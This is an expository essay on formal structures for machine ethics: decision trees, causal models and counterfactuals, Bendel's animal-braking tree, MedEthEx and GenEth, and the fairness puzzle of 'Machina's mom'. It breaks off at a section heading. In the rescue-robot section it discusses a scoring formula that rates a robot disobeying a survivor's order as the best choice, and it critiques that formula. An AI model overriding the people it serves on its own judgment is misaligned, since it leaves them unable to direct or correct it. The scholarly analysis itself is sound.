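# Decision Trees and Counterfactual Reasoning as Formal Structures for Machine Ethics

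## Decision trees, causal models and counterfactuals: the formal tools

Machine ethics is the study and design of machines that take moral considerations into account when they choose. The field combines computer science and moral philosophy, and its literature ranges from essays on what a machine may do to working prototypes. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 49 papers describing 48 systems that were built or specified in enough detail to build. Most researchers in the survey want to keep increasingly autonomous machines from doing harm. Some also expect that having to program moral theory will make it clearer. The survey points out that not acting also has moral weight, so forbidding machines to act wherever people disagree about ethics would itself be a moral choice.

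An aeroplane's autopilot is ethical in a loose sense, because its designers built it to keep passengers safe. The philosopher James Moor called such systems implicit ethical agents. He reserved the term "explicit ethical agent" for a machine that uses moral premises in its programming to reach decisions. An explicit agent needs a formal representation, because "be considerate to pedestrians" does not determine what a car does on a given road at a given moment. Someone has to decide which facts the machine records, which options it compares, and how the facts bear on the options. Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025) argue in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* that existing work covers only fragments of this task, and call for "intermediate representations" that break a dilemma into parts a program can handle.

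Designers of ethical machines can draw on three main families of moral theory. Under consequentialism, an act is good if it maximises well-being or utility. Under deontology, it is good if it conforms to the relevant moral rules or duties. Under virtue ethics, it is good if the agent shows moral virtues, such as courage, in doing it. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of a woman who steps in when teenagers harass an old man on the subway. Her act is good under all three theories, but a program would need different inputs for each. A consequentialist program would need the welfare of everyone in the carriage, a deontological one would need a duty to help people in distress, and one based on virtue ethics would need something about the woman's character. Few designers have tried to implement virtue ethics, because even a series of good deeds does not establish a virtue.

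Whichever theory a designer starts from, they can check whether a decision tree or a set of causal equations omits a moral consideration by looking for two situations that differ morally but produce the same tree, or the same equations with the same values. No program working from that tree or those equations can treat the two situations differently. A defender of the formalism can usually respond by adding a branch or a variable. The dispute is then over whether the addition captures the missing consideration or only relabels it.

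### Two things called a decision tree

The first kind, the rule tree, is a flowchart with yes/no questions at its nodes and actions at its endpoints. The machine starts at the top, answers each question it reaches, and takes the action at the end of the path. Each path amounts to one if-then rule. The tree contains no probabilities or values.

Upreti and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must pick one of two routes under three ranked aims: few casualties, then little physical damage, then little interference with its present course. That ranking can be written as a rule tree whose first question is "Would one route kill fewer people?" If so, the car takes that route; if not, it compares damage. Suppose the car is heading for three pedestrians on route A and could swerve onto route B, where there are two. Under this tree it swerves onto B, but if the question about interference came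 first, it would stay on A. The order of the questions expresses the moral judgement, and the designer has to defend that order on grounds outside the tree. Upreti and colleagues leave open whether the car may swerve. They also ask what happens if the car has information about the pedestrians' ages or professions. A rule tree without a question about age ignores age, but adding questions for such cases leads to a problem that Tolmeijer and colleagues raise for rule-based systems generally, which is that each exception makes the rule longer.

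Decision theorists use the same name for a picture of a decision problem, which the reference-work entry *Decision trees* describes as nodes for decisions and chance events, connected by lines. In such a choice tree, each branch from a chance node has a probability, and each path ends in an outcome, meaning whatever the designer describes and values there. Someone must still solve the tree to find out what to do.

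The method of solution is folding back: start at the endpoints, work towards the first node, and keep the best option at each choice node. Take a rescuer with two options. The first saves three people with probability 0.5 and otherwise saves nobody. The second saves one person for certain. Let each life saved count for 1. The endpoints of the risky branch then carry the values 3 and 0, and the endpoint of the safe branch carries 1. The chance node is worth the average of its endpoints, weighted by their probabilities:

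0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5

At the choice node, the rescuer compares 1.5 with 1, keeps the risky option and crosses out the other. Longer trees only require repeating this procedure. In SIUE's *A very fast intro to decision theory*, a walker at a fork must first work out what she would do at later forks. At one of these, the left path is worth 4 and the right path 5, so she crosses out the left path and carries the 5 back to the fork where she is standing.

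The rescuer's answer is fairly insensitive to changes in the probability, since the risky option wins whenever the chance of success exceeds one third. It is more sensitive to changes in the values. Folding back does not require three lives to count three times as much as one. If a designer set the value of saving three at 1.8, the chance node would be worth 0.9 and the certain rescue would win. The calculation also uses only the values and the probabilities, so if the rescuer had promised to come back for the one person, the promise would change nothing unless the designer wrote it into the description of an outcome.

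Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives the general formula. The expected utility of an act x is

$$EU(x) = \sum_y P(Y_x = y)\,U(y)$$

where U(y) is the value of outcome y and P(Y_x = y) is the probability that y would result if the agent did x. Upreti and colleagues use a larger version of the same sum. They weight each circumstance by its probability and each moral aim by its relevance in that circumstance, then pick the act with the highest total. One consequence is that a prohibition becomes a weight among other weights. A large enough gain elsewhere will outvote it, unless the designer attaches an enormous negative value to breaking it.

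### Causal models and interventions

The small x in P(Y_x = y) matters a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows why with the story of Cheryl, who now and then has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. On the entry's figures, she has a migraine on about 65 per cent of the days on which she eats a banana and on about 12 per cent of the others. Bananas do not cause her migraines, though. If she simply decides to eat one, the probability of a migraine is 26 per cent, exactly what it is if she decides not to. A choice tree with 0.65 and 0.12 on its branches would have her give up a harmless pleasure; one with 0.26 on both would not. (Some philosophers reply that Cheryl, once she knows she is deciding freely, should no longer think the old correlation applies to her, in which case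 both methods agree.)

To get the right numbers one needs a model of what causes what. A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations saying how the causes of each variable fix its value. Variables that have no equation are the background conditions, and their values come from outside the model. The Encyclopedia's example is a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
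- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

If the gas is connected (1), the knob is on high (3), the igniter is pressed (1) and the meat is on (1), then the gas level, the flame and the meat all have the value 3, which for the meat means well done.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. Setting the flame to low means replacing the equation for Flame with Flame = 1. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because changing the flame this way can alter its effects but not its causes. A randomised drug trial is similar. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so a patient's education or health insurance no longer influences whether they take it.

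Pearl defines counterfactuals with the same operation. "Y would have been y, had X been x" is true in a given situation if the solution for Y is y after we replace the equation for X with X = x. "If the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare" is true of the grill in this sense.

### Three steps and a forest fire

With the grill, all the background conditions were known in advance. Usually one has to infer them from what happened. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different, *given what did happen*. Pearl evaluates one in three steps. The first, abduction, uses what did happen as evidence to infer the background conditions. The second, action, is an intervention that makes the "had something been different" part true. The third, prediction, works out the consequences in the altered model under the inferred background conditions. Pearl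 describes this as explaining the past, bending the course of history as little as possible, and then predicting the future from there.

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, carry the procedure over to logic programs, which consist of if-then rules and use true and false where Pearl uses probabilities. Their eventual purpose is to test for double effect, the doctrine that harm foreseen as a side effect may be permissible where the same harm used as a means is not. They introduce the method with a forest fire. Lightning has struck, and the forest has burned. The program reads, in words:

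- There is a fire if there is a barbecue and the leaves are dry.
- There is a fire if there is no barbecue but there is lightning, and dry leaves lie on the ground.
- There is lightning if there is a storm.
- There are leaves on the ground if there is a storm.
- The leaves are dry.

Storm and barbecue are the background conditions because no rule explains them. The statement to evaluate is "If there had not been lightning, the forest fire would not have occurred."

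Abduction starts from the observed lightning, fire and leaves on the ground. There must have been a storm, because nothing else in the program produces lightning, but a storm explains the observations with or without a barbecue. Pereira and Saptawijaya first take the explanation that assumes less, the storm alone, and intervene to remove the lightning. The storm remains and the leaves still lie on the ground, but neither rule for fire applies, so there is no fire and the counterfactual holds. They then make the same intervention under the other explanation. The barbecue sets the dry leaves alight, so the forest still burns and the counterfactual fails.

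So the same rules, observations and intervention give opposite answers, depending on a fact that the observations did not settle. Pereira and Saptawijaya treat the choice between explanations as a pragmatic matter, handled with preferences or added constraints. That is reasonable for a forest, but harder to accept when the question is whether somebody's act made the difference to a death, because the verdict can then depend on a default that a programmer chose. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states that the three steps *define* what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model, and that the answers depend strongly on the details of the model.

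The "if" also has more than one reading. In a shorter version of the example, Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Conterfactual in Critical Morality*, delete the rule that leads from storm to lightning. The longer version keeps the rule and adds an override, since a program may need the original rules afterwards to justify its answer. Both versions keep the storm and set aside the law connecting it to lightning. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) examines the opposite reading, which keeps the laws and changes the background, so if there had been no lightning, there would have been no storm. This reading doesn't change the result for the fire under either explanation, but it does mean the leaves would have stayed on the trees.

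### Predicting an effect and looking back

Pearl separates two questions, "What if I make it happen?" and "What if I had acted differently?" The first is about the effect of an act. The second is a counterfactual, and evidence about what actually happened is relevant to its answer. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) states that the three-step procedure for counterfactuals also answers questions about interventions if the abduction step is left empty and the action step is kept.

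The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who did not recover from a disease, and nobody knows whether she took a certain drug. Estimating whether she would have recovered with it requires taking her failure to recover into account, not just the recovery rate among treated patients. Her failure to recover makes it less likely that she took the drug and more likely that she has a weak immune system, and both bear on how she would have done with treatment. A doctor deciding whether to treat the next patient can't use this kind of evidence, because that patient's outcome isn't known yet.

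The same separation appears in current work on self-driving cars. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) concerns models that generate video of how a traffic scene continues. Direct prediction takes the scene so far, adds a different action by the car, and generates what might follow. Counterfactual prediction also takes in what did follow, so that the other road users move as they did in the recording. If a cyclist swerved, the cyclist swerves again in the counterfactual video, whereas in direct prediction the cyclist's movement is a guess. A car choosing its next move has to rely on such guesses because the future hasn't been recorded, but an investigator asking whether braking earlier would have prevented a collision should use the recorded swerve.

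Statisticians often express counterfactuals as potential outcomes, a framework that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin and James Robins developed from the 1970s on. An individual's potential outcomes are the results that he or she would have under each available action. Only one of these outcomes is ever observed. In the Encyclopedia's example, Ted was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Among people like Ted, 11 per cent of those exposed to asbestos get lung cancer, compared with 6 per cent of those not exposed. The question is whether Ted would have stayed free of cancer without the asbestos.

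Every person belongs to one of four types, and the two percentages fit many different mixtures of the types. These are the extremes:

| Type | With asbestos | Without asbestos | Share in mixture 1 | Share in mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | cancer | cancer | 0.06 | 0 |
| Sensitive | cancer | no cancer | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Reverse sensitive | no cancer | cancer | 0 | 0.06 |
| Immune | no cancer | no cancer | 0.89 | 0.83 |

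Since Ted was exposed and got the disease, he is either doomed or sensitive, and the asbestos made the difference only if he is sensitive. The probability of that is 0.05 out of 0.11, or about 0.45, in the first mixture and 1 in the second. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if it can be computed in principle from observable data, and this one is not identifiable from the two percentages. Neither a larger sample nor a perfect experiment would help because, as Pearl notes of the parallel case in medicine, nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment. This matters for any rule that relies on counterfactual harm, meaning the amount by which an action leaves someone worse off than a stated alternative would have. It also matters if Ted sues his employer. The test in American civil law is whether it is more probable than not that he would have escaped the disease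 without the exposure, and that probability could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1. If we also make the plausible assumption that asbestos never protects anyone from lung cancer, which rules out the reverse sensitive type, the probability is about 0.45 and Ted would lose.

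## A car that brakes for animals and a rescue robot: moral rules as questions and scores

The rule tree is the easier of the two kinds of decision tree to build, because it needs no probabilities or values. Bendel's mid-2010s paper *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* gives a procedure for building one and applies it to a car that brakes for some animals. Bendel uses "simple moral machine" to mean a system that follows a few simple rules in the standard situations of its job. His examples include a robot vacuum cleaner that spares small animals, a wind turbine that stops for birds and bats, and a chatbot that gives a hotline number for the user's own country to anyone who says they plan to kill themselves.

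### Building the braking tree

Bendel's procedure has roughly seven steps:

1. Choose a system, and check that it can work as a simple moral machine, at least in part.
2. Choose one function. A car does many things, but this tree covers only braking.
3. State the goal. Is it to save lives or to avoid injuries? Does it concern humans or animals?
4. Write down the endpoints, which are the actions open to the machine. A drone that photographs wildlife but not people might have "don't photograph" and "photograph from great heights".
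5. Write the first question. For the vacuum cleaner it could be "Is there anything on my track?"
6. Annotate the questions with the assumptions behind them.
7. Add further questions, then check the whole tree for loops, dead ends and errors. Bendel thinks that 10 to 20 nodes are manageable.

The annotations record why each question is in the tree. Designers must include moral annotations, can add others about economic efficiency or operational safety, and can rank them all by priority. For example, a designer might assume that the drone can fly close to plants because drones hardly affect them. Bendel points out that newer research on communication and perception in plants puts this in doubt. Writing the assumption down at least lets critics challenge it. The annotations are only for people, and deleting them would not change how the machine acts.

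The braking tree starts with a check of the lane for objects less than 40 metres away. (Bendel would replace the fixed distance with a formula, since 40 metres may be too short at high speed and too long at low speed.) Here is what happens with a human, a rare animal and an insect:

- **A human.** There is an object in the lane and it is a human being, so the car makes an emergency stop. It needs no information about the person's age or sex.
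- **A rare animal.** There is an object, it is not human, and it is an animal. What happens next depends on the species. Bendel wants the car to avoid collisions with bigger animals and to give rare species special consideration, so for a lynx it brakes. He suggests that a car could also adjust its braking to an animal's age and health.
- **An insect.** The path is the same as for the lynx until the question about species. Insects and molluscs are exempt, so the car drives on.

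The tree has a separate branch for inanimate objects. The car brakes for large ones because they could damage it and endanger the passengers. Bendel admits that a nail can also do a lot of damage, but he would leave some such cases out to keep the tree manageable.

The insect exemption is economic. Braking for insects would defeat the purpose of driving, and Bendel remarks that in the warmer seasons the car might never move. The designer has therefore weighed insect lives against mobility before the car leaves the factory, and the car does no weighing itself. A moral annotation could assign great importance to insect lives, and the car would still drive on. The order of the questions also matters, as it did for the self-driving car with two routes. A rare beetle is both an insect and a member of a rare species, so it gets no protection if the question about insects comes first, but may get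 some if the question about rarity does.

### Drawbacks, and the case for small trees

Bendel lists practical and ethical weaknesses of his method. In practice, designers can create redundant branches, and the reasoning behind a question seldom fits on the screen, so it ends up in a separate document. On the ethical side, nothing in the procedure requires designers to consult a moral theory, and Bendel sees a risk that they will take a hands-on approach with a layman's understanding of morality. An endpoint can also be wrong even if the machine can carry it out.

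Another objection is that the decision tree works only with facts a machine can measure, such as size, species and rarity. Bendel writes that morality is more than measuring and following a list of rules, and that at its best it includes instincts and empathy. Many people would rather drive over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten, but a tree that protects rare species might make the car brake for the tarantula. Bendel thinks designers should not ignore these feelings, but he also sees a chance to make the debate more rational, since ugly animals and animals that matter for the ecological balance deserve protection too.

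Bendel also asks what happens when measurements are uncertain, or when people deliberately fool the sensors. Better cameras alone would not solve this problem, because a yes/no question has no room for "probably not". Suppose the car's software gives a probability of 0.1 that a shape on the road is a crouching child and 0.9 that it is a plastic bag. The more probable answer to "Is it a human?" is no, so the car would treat the shape as a small lifeless object and not brake. A choice tree would multiply the 0.1 by the badness of killing a child, and the car would almost certainly brake. The designer of a rule tree can get the same result by having the car answer yes whenever the probability is above a threshold such as 0.01. But choosing that threshold is a moral decision, and the designer makes it in the sensor software, outside the tree and its annotations. Bendel suggests trying Bayesian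 networks, which represent probabilities directly, as an alternative.

Bendel's main defence is to keep the machines simple. Debates about machine ethics tend to concentrate on military drones and cars that must choose whom to kill. Bendel replies that humans tend to fail in such situations too, even with high moral competence and empathy. Part of a complex machine can count as a simple moral machine if its task is narrow enough. A car that always makes an emergency stop for people and varies its braking for animals never has to compare the value of two human beings. He adds that the field should produce results rather than talk for 50 years.

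This is a good argument for the vacuum cleaner. It is weaker for the car, because braking for an animal can put humans at risk even if the tree's questions are only about animals. Bendel says emergency braking systems must always take tailgating cars into account, but his description of the tree mentions no question about them. If a lorry is close behind, stopping for a deer may injure the passengers, and then the car does have to weigh an animal against people, or one group of people against another.

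### Rules learned from ethicists' verdicts

A designer can have an algorithm choose the questions from cases with agreed answers instead of writing each one by hand. Azad-Manjiri (2014), in *A New Architecture for Making Moral Agents Based on C4.5 Decision Tree*, proposes this for an agent that guides health care workers. C4.5 is a standard algorithm that builds a tree from labelled examples by choosing, at each node, the question that best separates them. Here the examples are demonstrations, and the tree relates the morality of an action to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of biomedical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm (nonmaleficence), doing good (beneficence) and justice. Azad-Manjiri reports that the agent learns well.

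The best-documented work of this kind began earlier, with the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. Their program Jeremy followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each person would get from an action, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely this was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers and added up the results for everyone affected. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains that the researchers went beyond this theory because most ethicists believe it can permit violations of individual rights, such as killing one person to save five. They turned to W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which are obligations a person should try to satisfy unless a stronger duty overrides them. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case,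 so the researchers wanted to learn one from examples.

Their system MedEthEx handles one kind of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment. Should the health care worker accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind? Each of the two actions gets a number from −2 to +2 for preventing harm, for improving the patient's life, and for respecting autonomy. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 for autonomy, accepting a less than fully autonomous one scores +1, and trying again scores −1. This allows 18 possible cases, of which MedEthEx trained on four. The table gives each duty's score for the correct action minus its score for the other action:

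| Case | Correct action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For long-standing religious reasons, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. Because of false rumours, a patient refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3. A patient who has convinced himself that he has no cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
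| 4. A depressed patient refuses simple surgery on a facial growth that has ruined his social life | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The program derived a set of rules from these cases and their mirror images using inductive logic programming, which searches for if-then rules that cover all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. Under these rules, the worker should try again if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal.

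One could draw this as a small rule tree. The first question is whether the refusal is fully autonomous, and a yes leads straight to "accept". After a no, the next question is about harm and, if there is none, the last is about benefit. The tree differs from Bendel's in that nobody wrote its questions; they were derived from an ethicist's verdicts on cases. The input still depends on a hard judgement, because someone has to decide that the religious patient's refusal is fully autonomous and the depressed patient's is not. Anderson and colleagues require that the patient understand the situation and be sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. But applying those criteria to a religious belief is at least as contentious as the dilemma the program then solves.

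They also claim that simply giving each duty a fixed weight would not work. The table allows a check. Let h, b and a be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. A weighted sum gets case 1 right only if −4h − 4b + 3a is positive, so

3a > 4(h + b)

and it gets case 3 right only if 2h + 2b − 2a is positive, so

h + b > a

Together, the two give 3a > 4a, which is true only if a is negative. Respecting the patient's wishes would then count against an action, so no sensible weights fit both cases.

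This result depends on the scale, however. Suppose an ethicist scored accepting a fully autonomous refusal as 6 instead of MedEthEx's 2 and left all the other scores unchanged. Weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would then reproduce the learned rule in all 18 cases. The 6 works because the scores on the other side never add up to enough to outweigh it. A weighted sum can therefore imitate this rule, but only after someone has seen that full autonomy should settle the matter, which the learned rules state explicitly, and has picked a score that makes it do so.

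### More cases, more rules

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) extended the method to derive the duties themselves from a dialogue with an ethicist. They entered six cases for one domain, assisted driving, in which the system must decide whether to take control from the driver. The system should leave control with a driver who is speeding to a hospital with a passenger, but take over from one who is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason. It should also take over if a bale of hay lies ahead, another vehicle is close behind and the driver starts to brake.

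GenEth automatically detects a contradiction when an ethicist enters two cases with identical features but opposite verdicts. The ethicist then has to capture the moral difference between the cases, either by adding a feature that is present in only one of them or by using a finer scale for a feature that both share. The program cannot detect a missing feature if nobody has thought of a case that would reveal it.

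One clause of the principle learned from the six driving cases makes an action preferable if it does better at keeping the car in its lane, whatever else it does. Another makes an action preferable if it does better at preventing imminent harm to people. If a driver crosses the line to avoid a cyclist and the system could steer the car back into its lane, taking control is preferable under the lane clause and leaving the driver alone is preferable under the harm clause, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything an assisted driving system should do, and that more cases would refine the principle. Adding the cyclist case would correct this particular mistake, because GenEth would have to tighten the lane clause until it no longer gave the wrong answer.

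To evaluate GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 questions from four domains. Their answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88 per cent. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four matched it in 95 of 112 instances, about 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were also training cases, so the test is better evidence of whether ethicists share the verdicts that went into the system than of how well the rules extend to new situations. There was no question on which a majority of the ethicists disagreed with the system. Most of the disagreement was about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma from MedEthEx.

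Anderson and Anderson also compared their rules with a decision tree that an algorithm induced from the same driving cases. The rule extracted from the tree covered fewer cases outside the training set, and they found it harder to understand. Another advantage of their rules is that the system can justify an action by citing the clause that selected it and the cases behind that clause. Bendel's annotations serve a similar purpose, but a designer has to write them and update them whenever the tree changes.

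Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, later applied this kind of learning to a customer service chatbot. In their worked example, the program revises its rule as the trainer adds cases. The trainer first enters an answer that markets a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence, and labels it unethical. The program first hypothesizes that every answer is unethical. After the trainer adds an acceptable answer backed by evidence, the program narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence. After two more examples, the rule also covers answers that spread a false belief. An answer that exploits the customer's emotions without spreading a false belief remains acceptable, because the trainer labelled one that way. Many people would disagree with that label, since playing on fear can be manipulative even when every statement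 is true. Dyoub and colleagues ran the method on a small set of examples and left testing in real conversations for later. The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, lists their own later work, including a project on explanation in a "value-driven agent" from 2018 onwards.

### Scoring a rescue

Pflanzer, Traylor and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, return to weights. They start from the agent-deed-consequence model, which divides a moral judgement into judgements about the character of the person acting, the act itself, and its results. The three parts correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. For use in a machine, each part gets a score from 1 to 5, and the moral value M of a proposed solution is

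$$M = A\,W_A + D\,W_D + C\,W_C$$

where A, D and C are the scores for agent, deed and consequence, and the three weights add up to 1. The AI produces the scores, while a programmer or user sets the weights. The solution with the value closest to 5 is the most desirable.

They illustrate the formula with a robot in a partly collapsed building. It finds one person who is conscious, with a leg stuck under debris, and another who is unconscious and bleeding from the head. Two more victims lie deeper in the wreckage, but the robot has no way of knowing this. There are three scenarios:

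- **No consent.** The robot amputates without asking, gives first aid and takes both people out. They recover. The other two victims die.
- **Obedience.** The robot amputates with the person's consent and suggests searching for others. The person orders it to take the two of them out first, and it obeys. The result is the same.
- **Search.** The robot amputates with consent, but disobeys the order to leave and searches further, which puts the first two people at greater risk. It finds the other victims, and all four recover.

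Pflanzer and colleagues try two sets of weights. Consequences have the largest weight in both, because their imagined programmers want to save as many people as possible.

| Scenario | A | D | C | M with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | M with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consent | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 3.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 1.8 = 3.4 |
| Obedience | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 3.9 | 1.0 + 0.8 + 1.8 = 3.6 |
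| Search | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1.2 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 4.4 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 3.0 = 4.6 |

Searching scores highest both times. It beats obedience whenever the weight on consequences is more than half the weight on the agent, so the robot would disobey under most weightings a user is likely to try.

Surprisingly, cutting off someone's leg gets a 4 in the deed column whether or not the person consented. In the no-consent scenario, Pflanzer and colleagues explain the 4 by saying that the robot chose the most efficient way of possibly saving both people. In the obedience scenario, they call the deed good because of the consent but add that the robot did not save more people. Both explanations are at least partly about results, which already have their own column. If the obedient robot's deed got only a 4 because it did not save more people, it is hard to see why the searching robot, which had consent and saved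 everyone, does not get a 5.

Because the deed scores are equal, the weight on deeds has no effect on the ranking. Pflanzer and colleagues present the formula as flexible enough for a variety of ethical frameworks. But a strict deontologist who puts all the weight on the deed gets a three-way tie at 4, even though one robot amputates without consent and another disobeys a direct order.

One could repair the example by giving amputation without consent a 1, but the other scores can still outweigh it. A robot that amputates without consent and goes on to save all four people would score 4, 1 and 5. Its total is lower than the obedient robot's under the first set of weights (3.5 against 3.9) but higher under the second (4.0 against 3.6). A robot with the best deed score is sure to beat one with the worst only if the weight on deeds is greater than 0.5, which is more than the other two weights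 combined.

The agent score is also hard to interpret. The obedient robot gets a 5 because it helped, obeyed and gave full information, but these are all deeds, and good deeds alone do not establish a virtue. Pflanzer and colleagues recognise this difficulty and report experiments in which people saw a security robot as more benevolent when its description mentioned self-sacrifice. However, these experiments measure observers' impressions and do not give the robot a way to calculate its own agent score.

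### Facts the robot did not have

Both robots that leave with two survivors get a 3 for consequences, because two other people could have been saved. The score compares what happened with what would have happened if the robot had kept searching. That is a reasonable way to judge a rescue afterwards, but when the robot has to choose, it does not know whether anyone else is in the building or whether the building will hold. Yet Pflanzer and colleagues write that an AI able to compute the three scenarios at the same time would conclude that searching is the most ethical choice.

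They add that nobody can know the consequences for certain at the time. Either people assign C after the event, to evaluate the robot's behaviour, or the AI predicts it "with an acceptable degree of error". The prediction can change which action scores higher. Suppose C is 5 for a successful search, 1 for a collapse that kills everybody, and a certain 3 for leaving at once, with the agent and deed scores unchanged. The expected value of C for searching is then 1 + 4p, where p is the probability that the search succeeds. Searching beats leaving only if p is above about 0.69 under the first set of weights, or about 0.58 under the second. A robot that estimated p at 0.5 should leave under both. So the formula needs the probabilities of a choice tree before it can guide a decision, and the published table doesn't include any.

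### Adding factors that interact

North Carolina State University's press release about the work, *Mathematical Formula Tackles Complex Moral Decision-Making in AI*, explains that the three factors "interact with each other". In its example, a nurse lies to a patient with obnoxious demands so that she can treat someone in more urgent need. Lying is bad, but most people would find this lie acceptable.

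In a weighted sum, the factors don't interact. With a weight of 0.3 on deeds, lowering D from 4 to 2 lowers the total by 0.6 points, whether the nurse lies to help an urgent patient or for convenience. The purpose can raise A and the result can raise C, but neither changes how much the lie itself counts. A programmer could get round this by giving the nurse's lie a milder deed score, but then the programmer has judged how the factors interact, and the formula only adds up the results. MedEthEx handles this difficulty better, because under its rules preventable harm is a reason to try again only when the refusal is less than fully autonomous.

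The formula also conflicts with how Pflanzer and colleagues describe the model it comes from. They write that a moral judgement is positive if all three components are positive and negative if any of them is negative. An act with scores of 5, 1 and 5 should therefore be judged negative, but under the first set of weights it gets 3.8, which is more than the 3.6 for the robot that amputated without consent. The nurse's case does not fit the description either, since her deed is bad but the overall judgement is favourable.

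Pflanzer and colleagues answer this kind of criticism in two ways. First, they say the formula can only evaluate solutions, not develop them. This narrows their claim but doesn't resolve the problems with consent and the nurse's lie, which are problems of evaluation. Second, they say a human remains responsible. Whoever sets the weights must be able to justify them and explain the choice of ethical framework. They think this lets developers proceed without first settling which framework is correct.

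That arrangement makes somebody answerable for choosing 0.6 over 0.4, but the scores come from the AI. A note to the table of examples calls them arbitrary and says no scale exists for assigning them. According to the paper, people's ratings of outcomes will also be quite subjective. As long as amputation with consent and amputation without it both get a 4, changing the weights cannot make the deed score reflect the difference. For the score to reflect it, someone must write a scale for deeds and decide where amputation without consent belongs on it.

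## One good and two claimants: why a coin toss can matter

The rescue formula gave amputation the same deed score with and without consent, which a better scale could have corrected. Fairness is harder to represent in a choice tree because it can depend on branches that never occur.

A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to one of them outright, because the toss gives both a fair chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised the problem in 1967 as an objection to applying expected utility theory to decisions on behalf of society. Machina (1989) presented it as the story of a mother and her children in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. According to Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for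 Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, people sometimes call the example "Machina's mom".

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, describe a hospital with one kidney and two patients who need it equally and have equal rights to it. The patient who doesn't get it will die. They expect most people to find the death less bad if a fair lottery decided who got the kidney, because the patient who died would have had a chance.

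### No numbers fit the preference

If the treat is worth 1 whoever gets it, folding back values the toss at

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

which is no more than giving the treat away outright. Other values don't help. If it is worth 1 when Abigail gets it and 0.8 when Benjamin does, the toss is worth 0.9 and the mother should simply give it to Abigail. To represent her preference, she would need values u(A) and u(B) such that

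$$u(A) < 0.5\,u(A) + 0.5\,u(B) \quad\text{and}\quad u(B) < 0.5\,u(A) + 0.5\,u(B)$$

Adding the two inequalities gives u(A) + u(B) < u(A) + u(B), which is impossible. With MedEthEx, a designer could make a weighted sum match the learned rule by changing one score, but no scores work here as long as the endpoints record only who gets the treat.

The tree becomes stranger if the mother can choose again after the toss:

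```
First choice
├── Abigail gets the treat
├── Benjamin gets the treat
└── Toss the coin
    ├── Heads (0.5): second choice
    │   ├── Abigail gets the treat
    │   ├── Benjamin gets the treat
    │   └── Toss again (0.5 Abigail, 0.5 Benjamin)
    └── Tails (0.5): second choice
        ├── Abigail gets the treat
        ├── Benjamin gets the treat
        └── Toss again (0.5 Abigail, 0.5 Benjamin)
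```

Suppose we fold this tree back using the mother's own ranking, in which a toss beats giving the treat to either child outright. At the second choice, tossing again is best whether the coin landed heads or tails, and the same is true at every later choice. If each toss cost a penny, she would keep paying for the 50:50 chance she had at the start, and neither child would ever eat the treat. In Machina's story, the coin lands heads, Abigail wins, and Benjamin suggests tossing again.

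Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, point out that the dilemma gets worse if she slightly prefers Abigail to have the treat but still likes a toss better than either outright gift. If she consults the same ranking after the toss, she will never give the treat to Benjamin, even when he wins.

### Hammond's argument from consequences

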